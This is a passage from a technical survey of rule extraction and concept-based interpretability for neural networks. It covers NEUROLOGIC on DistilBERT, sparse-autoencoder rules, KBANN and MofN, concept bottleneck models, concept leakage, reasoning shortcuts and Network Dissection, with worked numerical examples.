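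Fidelity on scenes falls steeply as the number of classes grows. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to thresholding, since more classes require more filters and converting each one to a true-or-false value loses information. Another possible cause, on the ten-scene task, is that they learned the rules only from the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident. Rules learned from easy images may fail on harder ones.

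The paper does not state whether FOLD-SE-M learned from the true labels or from the network's answers. The difference hardly matters for traffic signs, because the network is right 98% of the time. For ten scenes, however, the network is wrong on 30% of test images, and there is no reason to expect rules learned from the true labels to repeat those errors.

### How NEUROLOGIC chooses predicates and builds rules

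ERIC and NeSyFOLD set each threshold without considering the classes. Geng and colleagues instead look for the threshold that best separates one class from the rest. For a class c and a threshold t, they define the purity of a unit as

purity(t) = (share of inputs in c with activation at least t) + (share of other inputs with activation below t)

Purity reaches its maximum of 2 when the unit is on for every input in the class and off for all others. If a unit is on for 90% of sad tweets and off for 80% of the rest, its purity is 1.7. A threshold so low that the unit is always on gives 1 + 0 = 1. The best threshold therefore never scores below 1, and a unit whose best score is 1 is useless for recognising the class.

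NEUROLOGIC calculates each unit's best purity for each class, then keeps the top k units for each class as its hidden predicates. It records which of these predicates are true for each training example in the class. Each distinct pattern becomes one clause, and NEUROLOGIC joins the clauses with "or" to form a rule in disjunctive normal form.

The paper illustrates this with four predicates and five inputs:

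| Pattern of p1, p2, p3, p4 | Number of inputs | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | p1 and p2 and p3 and p4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | p1 and p2 and p3 and not p4 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | p1 and p2 and not p3 and p4 |

The three clauses together simplify to "p1 and p2, and at least one of p3 and p4". An input with only p1 and p2 on does not satisfy the rule, although it may belong to the class and have no counterpart among the five examples. This becomes a serious problem with 15 predicates, which allow 32,768 patterns. The rule also ignores other classes, which may produce some of the same patterns.

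Geng and colleagues therefore use a decision tree to reduce the rule to a shorter one that separates the classes. For example, if p1 is off for every input outside the class, the tree needs only the condition "p1". The shorter rule is easier to read and covers unseen patterns, but it omits that p2 was on for every member of the class.

Few negated conditions remain after distillation. Geng and colleagues conclude that the units work as selective filters for particular patterns. However, the scarcity of negations may partly result from how the units are selected. The purity score favours units that are more active for the class than for other inputs, so a tree would mostly need to test whether they are on.

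### DistilBERT and the missing fidelity score

Geng and colleagues applied NEUROLOGIC to DistilBERT, a six-layer transformer with about 66 million parameters, fine-tuned on roughly 5,000 tweets labelled as anger, joy, optimism or sadness. They extracted a separate set of rules from each layer, starting with the top 15 units per class.

The last column below shows the range of fidelity that is possible given the accuracy of the rules and the model's accuracy of 80.59%.

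| Layer | Rule accuracy | Clauses, all classes | Average conditions per clause | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.92% | 240 | 4.4 | 19.5–58.3% |
| 2 | 43.70% | 226 | 4.3 | 24.3–63.1% |
| 3 | 62.84% | 280 | 5.1 | 43.4–82.3% |
| 4 | 66.92% | 245 | 4.6 | 47.5–86.3% |
| 5 | 78.89% | 149 | 4.7 | 59.5–98.3% |
| 6 | 80.58% | 114 | 4.7 | 61.2–99.99% |

At layer 6, a set of rules with 114 clauses is almost exactly as accurate as the model. Geng and colleagues describe the rules as faithful to the model's decision boundaries, but equal accuracy guarantees only about 61% agreement. Two unrelated classifiers with these accuracies would agree on roughly 66% of tweets if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes. The rules' agreement with the model, or fidelity, is probably much higher because they use the model's own activations, but the paper reports fidelity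 only for its small benchmarks. For DistilBERT, the appendix instead gives the accuracy of the top rule for each class.

Another problem is that NEUROLOGIC appears to build its rules from the true labels. The purity formula refers to "inputs from class c", and the published code takes "integer class labels". Neither mentions the model's predictions. If it does use the true labels, NEUROLOGIC selects units that separate sad tweets from other tweets, rather than tweets the model calls sad from tweets it doesn't.

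Used that way, the method resembles a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to find out what information they contain. Sawant and Krejčí point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) that finding information in a layer does not explain how the model uses it to produce an output. A unit could separate the emotions well and still have no effect on the model's answer.

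The difference may be small in practice. Models usually fit their training examples better than new ones, so the true labels and the model's predictions probably matched on most of the training tweets. But the tweets where they differ are the model's mistakes, which matter most to an auditor. Replacing the labels in the code with the model's predictions would be a simple fix.

The published code uses the activations at only one position, that of a special marker placed before the text, from which the model takes its final answer. Accuracy is low at layer 1 and rises in later layers, probably because the marker's activations have not yet gathered much of the necessary information at layer 1. The layer as a whole may still contain that information, since the model itself reaches 80.59% accuracy from the first layer's activations by using those at every word. The average purity of the selected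 units also rises, from 1.1 in the early layers to 1.8 in the late ones, which fits this explanation.

### Rules over sparse autoencoder features

All these methods give each predicate a single unit or filter, but one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. If x is the list of activations, then

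x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is a fixed direction that the autoencoder has learned and each f is the strength of that feature for the current input. Training penalises both the error in reconstructing x and the total strength of the features, so most of the strengths are zero. The features that remain can serve as the vocabulary for rules.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote rules over such features for GPT-2 small, an early language model. The rules describe a step inside the model instead of its final answer. An attention head is a component that collects information from earlier positions in the text, and the rules predict whether a feature in its output will be active, given the features that enter it.

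An earlier word's effect on an output feature depends on two scores. The attention score sets how strongly the current word draws on the earlier one, and the value score sets whether the earlier word raises or lowers the feature. A "skip-gram" rule applies when both scores are high. For example, one feature becomes active at the word "then" when "If" appeared earlier.

Other words can cancel such a rule. One feature in the first layer marks the end of a web address. It becomes active at "com" if "://" came before, but the word "twitter" suppresses it. Attention is proportional to e raised to the attention score. To illustrate how the suppression can happen with invented numbers, suppose "://" has an attention score of 2 and a value score of 1, and five other words have scores of 0.

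1. "://" receives 7.4 / (7.4 + 5), or 60%, of the attention, so the output feature has a strength of 0.60.
2. Add "twitter", with an attention score of 3 and a value score of −0.5. It takes 62% of the attention and leaves 23% for "://". The total is 0.23 − 0.31 = −0.08, so the feature switches off.
3. Add a second "://". The total becomes 0.37 − 0.25 = 0.12, and the feature is on again.

The second step is what Friedman and colleagues call an absence rule, and the third is a counting rule, in which the result depends on how often each word appears. People usually interpret a feature by looking at texts that activate it strongly, but those texts rarely show what switches it off.

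To confirm the effect, the researchers took texts that activated first-layer features and inserted one to four copies of a suppressing word at the start. The average activation fell as they added copies. Only 5 to 25% of the texts with a matching skip-gram naturally contained a suppressing word, so omitting an absence rule would have little effect on the results of a test on ordinary text.

Friedman and colleagues report that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well, although the rules work less well in higher layers. They measured precision, the share of a rule's positive predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of active cases that the rule finds. The test was fairly easy because, for each feature, it used only the 100 text passages with the highest activation and 100 with none, leaving out weak activations.

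The equal numbers also make precision higher than it would be in ordinary text. If a set of rules finds 90% of active cases and wrongly predicts activity in 10% of inactive ones, its precision is 90% when the two are equally common, but only about 8% when the feature is active in 1% of cases.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025) explains a network's answers as weighted sums of features instead of if-then rules. It applies a sparse autoencoder to the network's last hidden layer to obtain the features. The steps from these features to the output are all linear, so they combine into a single weight for each feature and class. These weights describe exactly how the features determine the answer.

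Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, also use a weighted sum. They trained a language model, Gemma-2-2B, to recognise AI-generated text and extracted sparse features from four of its layers. They kept only the features whose written descriptions predicted their activity well, then used them to fit a simple, readable classifier to labelled texts. On one test set, the language model scored 75.2% and the classifier 75.4% on F1, which combines precision and recall.

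Those scores do not show that the two make the same decisions. On another test set, RAID, both were set to wrongly flag 5% of human-written texts. The detector caught 74.9% of AI-generated texts and the readable classifier caught 64.5%, so they disagreed on at least 10% of the AI-generated texts.

Another version, which used features from the original Gemma model before any training in detection, did much better, with an F1 score of 92.2% on the first test set. But its weights cannot explain the trained detector's decisions, because it never uses that detector's activations. The choice between the two versions is another case of Zhou's dilemma.

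### What thresholding discards

A threshold removes the difference between a weak activation and a strong one. Suppose a network outputs 1 when the sum of two units, u and v, is above 1, and the threshold for each predicate is 0.5.

| u | v | Predicates | Sum | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | u on, v off | 1.1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | u on, v off | 0.9 | 0 |

The two inputs have the same predicates but different outputs, so no rule over these predicates can match the network on both, however good the rule learner is. More thresholds per unit would help, as in the XOR network from xDNN(ASP), but would make the rules longer.

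Grouping the test inputs by their pattern of predicates separates the fidelity lost to thresholding from the fidelity lost to the rule learner. The best possible rule gives each group the network's most common answer within it. If 100 inputs share a pattern and the network puts 70 of them in one class and 30 in another, any rule must disagree with it on at least 30. Adding up the agreements across groups gives the highest fidelity that the predicates allow on that test set, and any further loss is due to the rule learner. The calculation is useful for five or ten predicates. With 512 filters, nearly every image has its own pattern, and the limit is close to 100% whatever the thresholds are.

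Extracting rules from an image network can also discard information about position. For a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional stage of VGG16 produces 512 grids of 7 by 7 activations, or 25,088 numbers. ERIC reduces them to 512 true-or-false values, which don't record where in the image a filter responded. A filter that responds weakly across a whole image can have the same total activation as one that responds strongly to a single object.

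One possible improvement is to combine units before applying the threshold. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) groups filters that produce similar grids and turns each group into one predicate. Grouping may suit networks that spread a feature over several filters.

Another approach is to train the network so that its activations are already close to 0 or 1. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, replaced the final classification layer of an image transformer with a layer of 128 units. Training pushed these units towards 0 or 1, kept most of them off and made images of the same class produce similar patterns. FOLD-SE-M then learned rules from the 128 values.

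On ten scenes, the rules were 94% accurate, compared with 76% for an ordinary transformer. Over seven tasks, they were 5.1 percentage points more accurate on average, whereas NeSyFOLD's rules had been about 10 points less accurate than their networks. This suggests that thresholding reduces accuracy only slightly when training prepares the network for it.

The gain over the ordinary transformer probably comes from the new training objectives, since rules cannot add information that the units lack. These rules also do not explain the ordinary transformer. They are 94% accurate and it is 76% accurate, so the two must disagree on at least 18% of images.

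### How much of the network a latent rule covers

Padalkar and Gupta's rules are remarkably short. They need 3 rules for 3 scenes, 10 for 10 scenes and 43 for 43 traffic signs. For bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, the whole list is:

1. If one particular unit is on, answer "bedroom".
2. Otherwise, if a second unit is off, answer "bathroom".
3. Otherwise, if a third unit is on, answer "kitchen".

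The traffic-sign rules use 44 different units for 43 classes, or roughly one unit per class. By the time an image reaches this layer, the encoder has almost finished classifying it, and the rules mostly translate the result into class names. A rule can therefore be short because little of the classification is left to explain.

The same is true to some extent of the rules for DistilBERT. In the last layer, the best single unit for joy has a purity of 1.85, so its accuracy on joyful tweets and its accuracy on other tweets average about 92%. A rule that tests this unit comes close to restating the answer, much like Prophecy's rule for the digit 5. A reader would want to know how the model turned the words of a tweet into that activation, but the rule does not cover the six layers where this happened.

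The number of layers that rules replace is only a rough measure of how much of the network they cover. Rules over the last convolutional layer of VGG16 replace three of its 16 layers, but those three contain about 90% of the network's weights. The rules still leave out the steps that turn pixels into recognisable patterns. Rules over an earlier layer cover more of the computation, but the results for ERIC and NEUROLOGIC show that they usually match the network less well.

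Rules may not cover every feature, even within the chosen layer. *XNNTab* (2025) uses rules over the original inputs to describe the sparse features of a tabular network, but some features get no rule. The network still includes every active feature in the sum that determines its prediction, so a reader who sees only the described features is missing part of that sum.

Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues avoid hidden units in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*. Their rules test the values of pixels and the probability that a small patch of the image belongs to a class. The rules show a reader where the evidence is, but not why a patch received a high probability, because the probabilities come from another neural network. The rules also describe a purpose-built model, and there are many rules when the photographs are varied.

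Their fidelity score also hides gaps in coverage, because it counts an image that no rule covers as agreement with the model. If no rule covers 20% of the images and the rules match the model on 90% of the rest, the reported fidelity is 92%.

Even for the layers they cover, the rules from ERIC, NeSyFOLD and NEUROLOGIC may not describe how the network computes its answer, because all three methods learn only from activations that occur on ordinary inputs. An interchange intervention could test a rule such as "if LW and not SG, then street" by copying filter SG's activations from an image where SG is on into a street image. If no other street rule applies after the change, the network should stop answering "street". The predicate sets only a lower limit for "on", so copying from a real image also supplies specific activations to use.

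## Units given a meaning in advance

ERIC's codes for filters, such as LW and SG, are meaningless to a reader. One way to get readable rules is to assign meanings to hidden units before training, or to teach the network those meanings as it learns. The names are reliable only if each unit has its intended meaning after training.

### KBANN

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, started with specialists' rules that were only roughly right. Their system, KBANN, turns the rules into a network, and ordinary training on examples then corrects the network. A final step extracts the improved rules. Ciatto and colleagues call building knowledge into a predictor "injection" and counted 117 methods that do it.

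KBANN gives every conclusion in the rule base its own unit. Strong connections represent the conditions of each rule, and weak connections to other units let training add new conditions. For the rule "A if B and C, and not D", illustrative weights of 4, 4 and −4 and a bias of −6 give a sum of 2 when the conditions hold, so a sigmoid unit outputs 0.88. Any other combination gives a sum of at most −2 and an output of 0.12 or less. The unit can therefore be called A before training begins.

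Reading rules back out relies on two assumptions. First, every unit in the trained network is either nearly fully on or nearly off, so a connection passes on its whole weight or nothing. A steeper sigmoid makes this roughly true. Second, training does not much change what a unit means, so the unit that started as A can keep its name. Towell and Shavlik examined trained networks and found the meanings usually quite stable, but they also cited a 1986 paper by Sutton suggesting this may not be true in general.

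### SUBSET and MofN

Towell and Shavlik compared two ways of reading out the rules. SUBSET, their version of the standard approach at the time, looks for sets of conditions that switch a unit on whatever its other inputs do. Suppose B, C and D each have a weight of 2, E has a weight of −2, and the bias is −3. SUBSET finds four rules for A:

- B and C and D
- B and C, and not E
- B and D, and not E
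- C and D, and not E

All four follow from a single M-of-N rule, "3 of {B, C, D, not E}".

The number of sets to search doubles with each extra connection. Saito and Nakano capped each rule at four conditions and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. SUBSET instead limits the number of rules it searches for at each unit.

The second method, MofN, looks for the shared pattern directly. It treats connections with similar weights as interchangeable, and has six steps:

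1. Group each unit's incoming connections by weight, merging the closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
3. Delete groups that can never change whether the unit is on, and groups that make no difference on any training example.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases, using a steeper sigmoid.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with a threshold.
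6. Where possible, replace the weighted rule with plain M-of-N rules.

In one example, a unit has seven incoming connections, four with an average weight of 1.1 and three with an average weight of 6.1. The four weak connections add at most 4.4, so with one strong connection they reach 10.5, while two strong connections alone reach 12.2. If the threshold is between those two values, the weak connections never affect whether the unit activates, so MofN deletes them, leaving a "2 of 3" rule.

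Step 6 can produce several rules. Suppose A is on when

5.1 × (number true of B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true of X, Y, Z) > 10

MofN rewrites this as "2 of {B, C, D, E}", "1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z}", and "X and Y and Z". MofN keeps the weighted version if rewriting it would take more than five rules.

Step 5 is exact, but only for the simplified network that the earlier steps produce, so fidelity to the original network still needs testing.

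### Results on two DNA tasks

The first task was to recognise promoters among 106 DNA sequences, half of which were promoters. The 14 starting rules classified none of the sequences as promoters, so they were 50% accurate. The second task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 examples for this task, and the 21 starting rules were 61% accurate.

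On promoters, MofN's rules were significantly more accurate than those from SUBSET or from three methods that learn or revise rules without a neural network. MofN's rules and the networks did not differ significantly in accuracy. On splice junctions, MofN, the networks and an ordinary C4.5 learner did not differ significantly, and SUBSET was much worse.

Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity separately for examples the network got right and examples it got wrong, an early use of the finer measures described above. Their figures are for training examples.

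| Task | Method | Fidelity | Where the network is right | Where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |

The last row is doubtful, because a weighted average of 98% and 10% can reach 99% only through rounding. Even so, the table clearly shows that MofN's rules generally copied less than a third of the networks' mistakes. Towell and Shavlik think deleting unimportant connections removed some of the networks' overfitting, which would also explain why the rules were sometimes more accurate than the networks.

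The units' names made the promoter rules useful to biologists. The starting rules required two binding sites, "minus 35" and "minus 10", and a suitable twist of the DNA, "conformation". MofN reduced a network of about 3,000 connections to nine rules, while SUBSET needed 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. The MofN rules kept both binding sites but dropped conformation. A program that edits rules directly also dropped it, so the result probably reflects the data rather than a quirk of MofN.

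When the rule base lacks a term the task needs, training adapts an existing unit to fill the gap. This often changes the unit's meaning so much that its old name becomes misleading. Towell and Shavlik suggest flagging rules altered in this way for review. Spare hidden units would give the network room for the missing term, but those units would have no names.

Wrong starting rules can also prevent learning. One of the MONK's problems is to recognise when exactly two of six conditions hold. Towell and Shavlik started networks from 15 faulty versions of this rule, and seven of the networks could not learn even their training examples. A network with random starting weights learned the problem reliably from 47% of the possible inputs.

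### Concept bottleneck models

KBANN needs a rule base, which few tasks have. The method in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) needs only a list of concepts and examples that people have annotated with them. It resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and trains each unit to predict its concept. The layers after it receive only these units' values. For a knee x-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the network's final output is a grade for the severity of arthritis.

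There are three ways to train such a model. The independent version trains the upper part on the true concept values, and the sequential version trains it on the values that the finished lower part predicts. The joint version trains both parts together to reduce

error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With λ at 0, the units are under no pressure to match their names.

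Koh and colleagues tested the models on 36,369 x-ray records with 10 concepts and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour. In the table, x-ray errors are root mean square errors, and the arthritis grade runs from 0 to 3. The standard model has no concept units, so its concept errors come from linear probes trained on its activations.

| Model | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
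|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Using named units lowered accuracy on the birds but not on the x-rays. The joint model's error rate of 3.1% over 112 concepts means that it got an average of three or four concepts wrong per photograph.

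The bird annotations leave some doubt about what the units learned. To remove noise, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, all of them were given that label. A unit can therefore predict "black wings" by recognising a crow, without using the wings.

A better test of a unit's name is to correct the unit's value. If the unit for bone spurs really represents bone spurs, replacing a wrong prediction with the true value should usually improve the final answer. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ set to 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the upper part of the network was using the units' values in a way their names didn't describe.

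Later work has reduced the need for human annotation. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists methods that add concepts to models after training, use language models to propose concepts, or learn soft rules and decision trees over the concepts.

### Logic explanations over concepts

Koh and colleagues' models do not produce rules, because the step from concepts to answer is a small network or a weighted sum. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, designed a layer for this step from which rules can be read. It gives each class its own set of weights and works as follows:

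1. For each concept j, add up the absolute values of the weights that leave it. Call the total γⱼ.
2. Calculate the concept's relevance, e^((γⱼ − γ_max)/τ), where γ_max is the largest total and τ is a constant. The most important concept has a relevance of 1.
3. Multiply each concept's score by its relevance before passing it on. A penalty during training pushes the network to rely on few concepts.
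4. Keep the concepts with a relevance of at least 0.5, and count each as true if its score is at least 0.5.
5. For each example that the network puts in the class, join the true concepts and the negated false ones with "and". Join the results with "or" and simplify.

If the totals are 3.0, 2.8 and 1.0 and τ is 1, the relevances are 1, 0.82 and 0.14. The rule then mentions only the first two concepts. Simplification reduces "(person and nose) or (not person and nose)" to "nose".

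The resulting formulas are short but do not describe the network exactly. In the example, the rule leaves out the third concept, which still reaches the network at 14% of its strength and could change an answer. Thresholds also discard information, as they do in ERIC and NEUROLOGIC, so the formula can differ from the network's answer even though Barbiero and colleagues write the two as equivalent. Their remedy is to split a concept into finer ones.

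The layer doesn't require human-defined concepts. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) uses it to describe graph networks with formulas over concepts that the system learns, which brings back the problem of naming the concepts afterwards.

### Concept scores that carry extra information

A unit can predict its concept perfectly and still carry information about something else. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) traces the finding to two 2021 papers, one by Margeloiu and colleagues and the other by Mahinpei and colleagues. The Mahinpei paper showed that when concepts are continuous scores, the upper part of a model can use them to get information about other concepts or the answer.

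*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a demonstration in which a model has to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts. Suppose the concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4", and all ten digits are equally common. Both concepts are false for the other eight digits, half of which are odd. A model that receives only true-or-false values has to guess on those eight, so its accuracy cannot exceed 20% + 40% = 60%.

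Scores between 0 and 1 allow it to do better. A 9 looks slightly like a 4 and an 8 looks slightly like a 3, so a 9 might score 0.08 on "is a 4" and an 8 might score 0.08 on "is a 3". The upper part of the model can learn to use these small scores to tell odd digits from even ones. The concept predictions are still perfect, since only real 3s and 4s score above 0.5.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures the effect as

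leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the answer, c the true-or-false concepts and ĉ the scores. H is the entropy that remains in the answer once the values after the bar are known. In the digit example, H(y | c) is 0.8 bits: one full bit of uncertainty for 80% of the digits and none for the rest. Suppose the faint scores point to the right answer for 80% of the other odd digits and 80% of the other even ones. The remaining entropy is then 0.58 bits, the leakage is 0.22 bits and the model's accuracy rises to 84%. But the best rule over the two concepts would match this model on only 60% of digits, because it has to give the same answer for all eight of the others.

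*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage in another way, by adding concepts one at a time, starting with those least related to the answer. At each stage, it compares how well the learned scores predict the answer with how well the true concept values do. If the scores for irrelevant concepts predict the answer well, they must contain information about something other than those concepts.

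More elaborate designs often leak more. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. In one training run per model, leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a design that represents each concept by several numbers, and 0.108 for a probabilistic design. A fourth design scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so low leakage is not evidence that a model uses its concepts.

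The simplest remedy is to pass on only true-or-false values, as described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). This would reduce the digit model's accuracy from 84% to 60%, because its two concepts are not enough for the task. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead adds a training penalty on extra information. With this penalty, accuracy rose steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts, which suggests that the upper part was using them as intended.

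### Reasoning shortcuts

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a network recognises concepts and a fixed set of rules derives the answer from them. The rules are known in advance, so they don't need to be extracted. Training often supplies only the correct answers, not labels for the concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews reasoning shortcuts, a modern form of the symbol grounding problem in which the system gives accurate answers that obey the rules but has attached the concepts to the wrong things.

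Their main example is a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The network could swap the two concepts, so that its "pedestrian" unit responds to red lights and its "red light" unit to pedestrians.

| Pedestrian in view | Red light in view | Swapped "pedestrian" unit | Swapped "red light" unit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | Go |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0 | Stop |
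| Yes | No | 0 | 1 | Stop |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | Stop |

The car makes the same decisions as it would with the correct concepts. More training data of this kind would not help, since the table already covers every combination. The rule also passes the intervention tests described earlier, because setting either unit to 1 makes the car stop, as the rule predicts. The rule describes exactly how the units determine the decision. Only the names are wrong, so when the car stops for a pedestrian, the explanation will be that there was a red light.

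Correcting one unit at a time, as Koh and colleagues did, would reveal the swap. When only a pedestrian is in view, the "red light" unit is 1, but its true value is 0. Replacing 1 with 0 leaves both units off, and the car goes. But this test requires someone to annotate what is in view.

The swap becomes dangerous when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues imagine the same network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. When a pedestrian is on the road, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

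The swap is one of many shortcuts. If the network can confuse any combination of concepts with any other, it can read each of the three "stop" combinations as any of the three and still decide correctly, but it must read the single "go" combination as itself. That gives 3³ = 27 ways to get every decision right, of which 26 are shortcuts. For XOR of two binary images, the same count gives 15 shortcuts. If the network reads each image separately with the same recogniser, only one shortcut remains, in which it takes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0. Marconato and colleagues describe software that estimates such counts before anyone trains a model.

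### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to annotate the concepts. Koh and colleagues' bird data has 11,788 photographs with 112 attributes each, or about 1.3 million values, and their x-ray data has about 364,000 values. Even this many annotations may not be enough, because a flexible network can learn the annotated combinations of concepts correctly and still confuse concepts in other combinations. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires examples of every combination, and 112 true-or-false concepts have about 5 × 10³³ combinations.

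Marconato and colleagues compare remedies that require fewer resources. The last two columns show whether each removed all shortcuts in tests on sums of handwritten digits and on real driving images.

| Remedy | Extra annotation | Digit sums | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotate the concepts | Concept values for many examples | Yes | No |
| Compare inputs with a few typical examples | A few annotated examples per concept | Yes | No |
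| Train on several tasks at once | Answers for each extra task | Yes | Not tested |
| Infer likely concepts from the answer and the rules | None | Yes | No |
| Require the concepts to reconstruct the input | None | Yes | Not tested |
| Encourage varied concept predictions | None | Not tested | No |

No remedy, including full concept annotation, has removed every shortcut on the driving images. The methods that need no annotation also have known gaps. Requiring a network to reconstruct the image makes it less likely to merge two digits into one concept, but a network that consistently swaps the two digits can still reconstruct the image.

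Extra tasks have to be chosen carefully, because some still allow wrong readings. Suppose the training data consists of two pairs of images, a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Also asking for the product would still let the network read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, which changes neither the sum nor the product, although Marconato and colleagues say it rules out every wrong reading. A third task, asking whether the first digit is larger than the second, would rule out the remaining wrong readings. Adding two more sums to the training data, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, would also leave only the correct reading, without the product or the third task.

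Changing the rules can also help. A rule that red and green lights never appear together would reveal the swap whenever a pedestrian and a green light are both in view, because the network would output red and green at once. This method needs no annotation, but it does need an expert who can find a suitable rule. It is not an option for addition, because the rules of arithmetic are fixed.

Annotators can also concentrate on the doubtful concepts. One method trains five to ten accurate networks and encourages them to use different concepts. A person supplies annotations where the networks disagree, as they would about pedestrians and red lights. A large pretrained model can annotate the images instead, but such models still get some basic visual concepts wrong.

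Concept bottleneck models have a further problem: they learn the rules as well as the concepts, and both can be wrong together. Marconato and colleagues use the example of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd, with training pairs that never have an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. Annotating the concepts may not prevent such errors, since a model can predict its concepts accurately and still learn the wrong rule. With an extracted rule, a reader could at least see the subtraction before the model is given such a pair.

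## Naming units after training

The units of a concept bottleneck model have assigned meanings, but most networks are trained without them. To make a rule such as "if LW and not SG, then street" readable, someone has to find out after training what each filter responds to.

People can name units by hand. In *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), a network reads a three-by-three board of handwritten digits that stand for X, O or blank. The researchers checked which of the three each output unit responded to and named the unit after it. d'Avila Garcez and co-authors ask clinicians to attach meanings to the filters that appear in rules extracted from an X-ray network. Larger networks have hundreds of units and no short list of possible meanings, so researchers have automated the naming.

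### How label errors add up

A label approximates a hidden predicate, just as a rule approximates a network. The label's fidelity is the share of inputs on which the label and the predicate are both true or both false. If a filter labelled "bathtub" is on for 90 of 100 bathtub photographs and off for 90 of 100 other photographs, the label has 90% fidelity on those 200 images.

Suppose a rule has three predicates, and each label matches its unit on 90% of inputs. If the errors are independent, all three labels are right on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of inputs. In the worst case, the errors never overlap, and all three are right on 100 − 3 × 10 = 70%. If the errors always coincide, all three are right on 90%.

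| Predicates in the rule | All labels right, independent errors | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 0% | 90% |

ERIC's rules for road scenes average about five conditions, so with labels of this quality, every label in a typical rule would be correct on only about 59% of images.

The effect of a wrong label depends on how people use the rule. If the network's activations still determine whether each predicate is true, the answer stays the same but the reader gets a false reason for it. If a person checks the conditions by looking at the photograph, the answer can change too, though not always, because a rule joined by "and" fails as soon as one condition is false, whatever the other labels. If the unlabelled three-predicate rule matches the network on 95% of inputs, the labelled version matches it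 on at least 95 − 30 = 65%.

### Overlap with annotated image regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, named convolutional filters by comparing them with 1,197 visual concepts. They used images in which people had marked objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, along with labels for scenes, textures and colours. The method has five steps:

1. Run the images through the network and record the filter's activation at every position.
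2. Set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the annotations and mark the area above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that belong to both the marked area and the concept, and divide by the number that belong to at least one of them.
5. If the best score is above 0.04, give the filter that concept's name.

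The score in step 4 is called intersection over union. If the filter marks 100 pixels, the concept covers 100 pixels and they share 8, the score is 8/192, or just over 0.04. The filter gets the concept's name although 92% of its marked area lies elsewhere. But if the concept covers 2,000 pixels and contains all 100 marked ones, the score is still only 0.05. A filter that scores near the threshold can therefore have a nearly useless label, or it can be one that never fires outside its concept.

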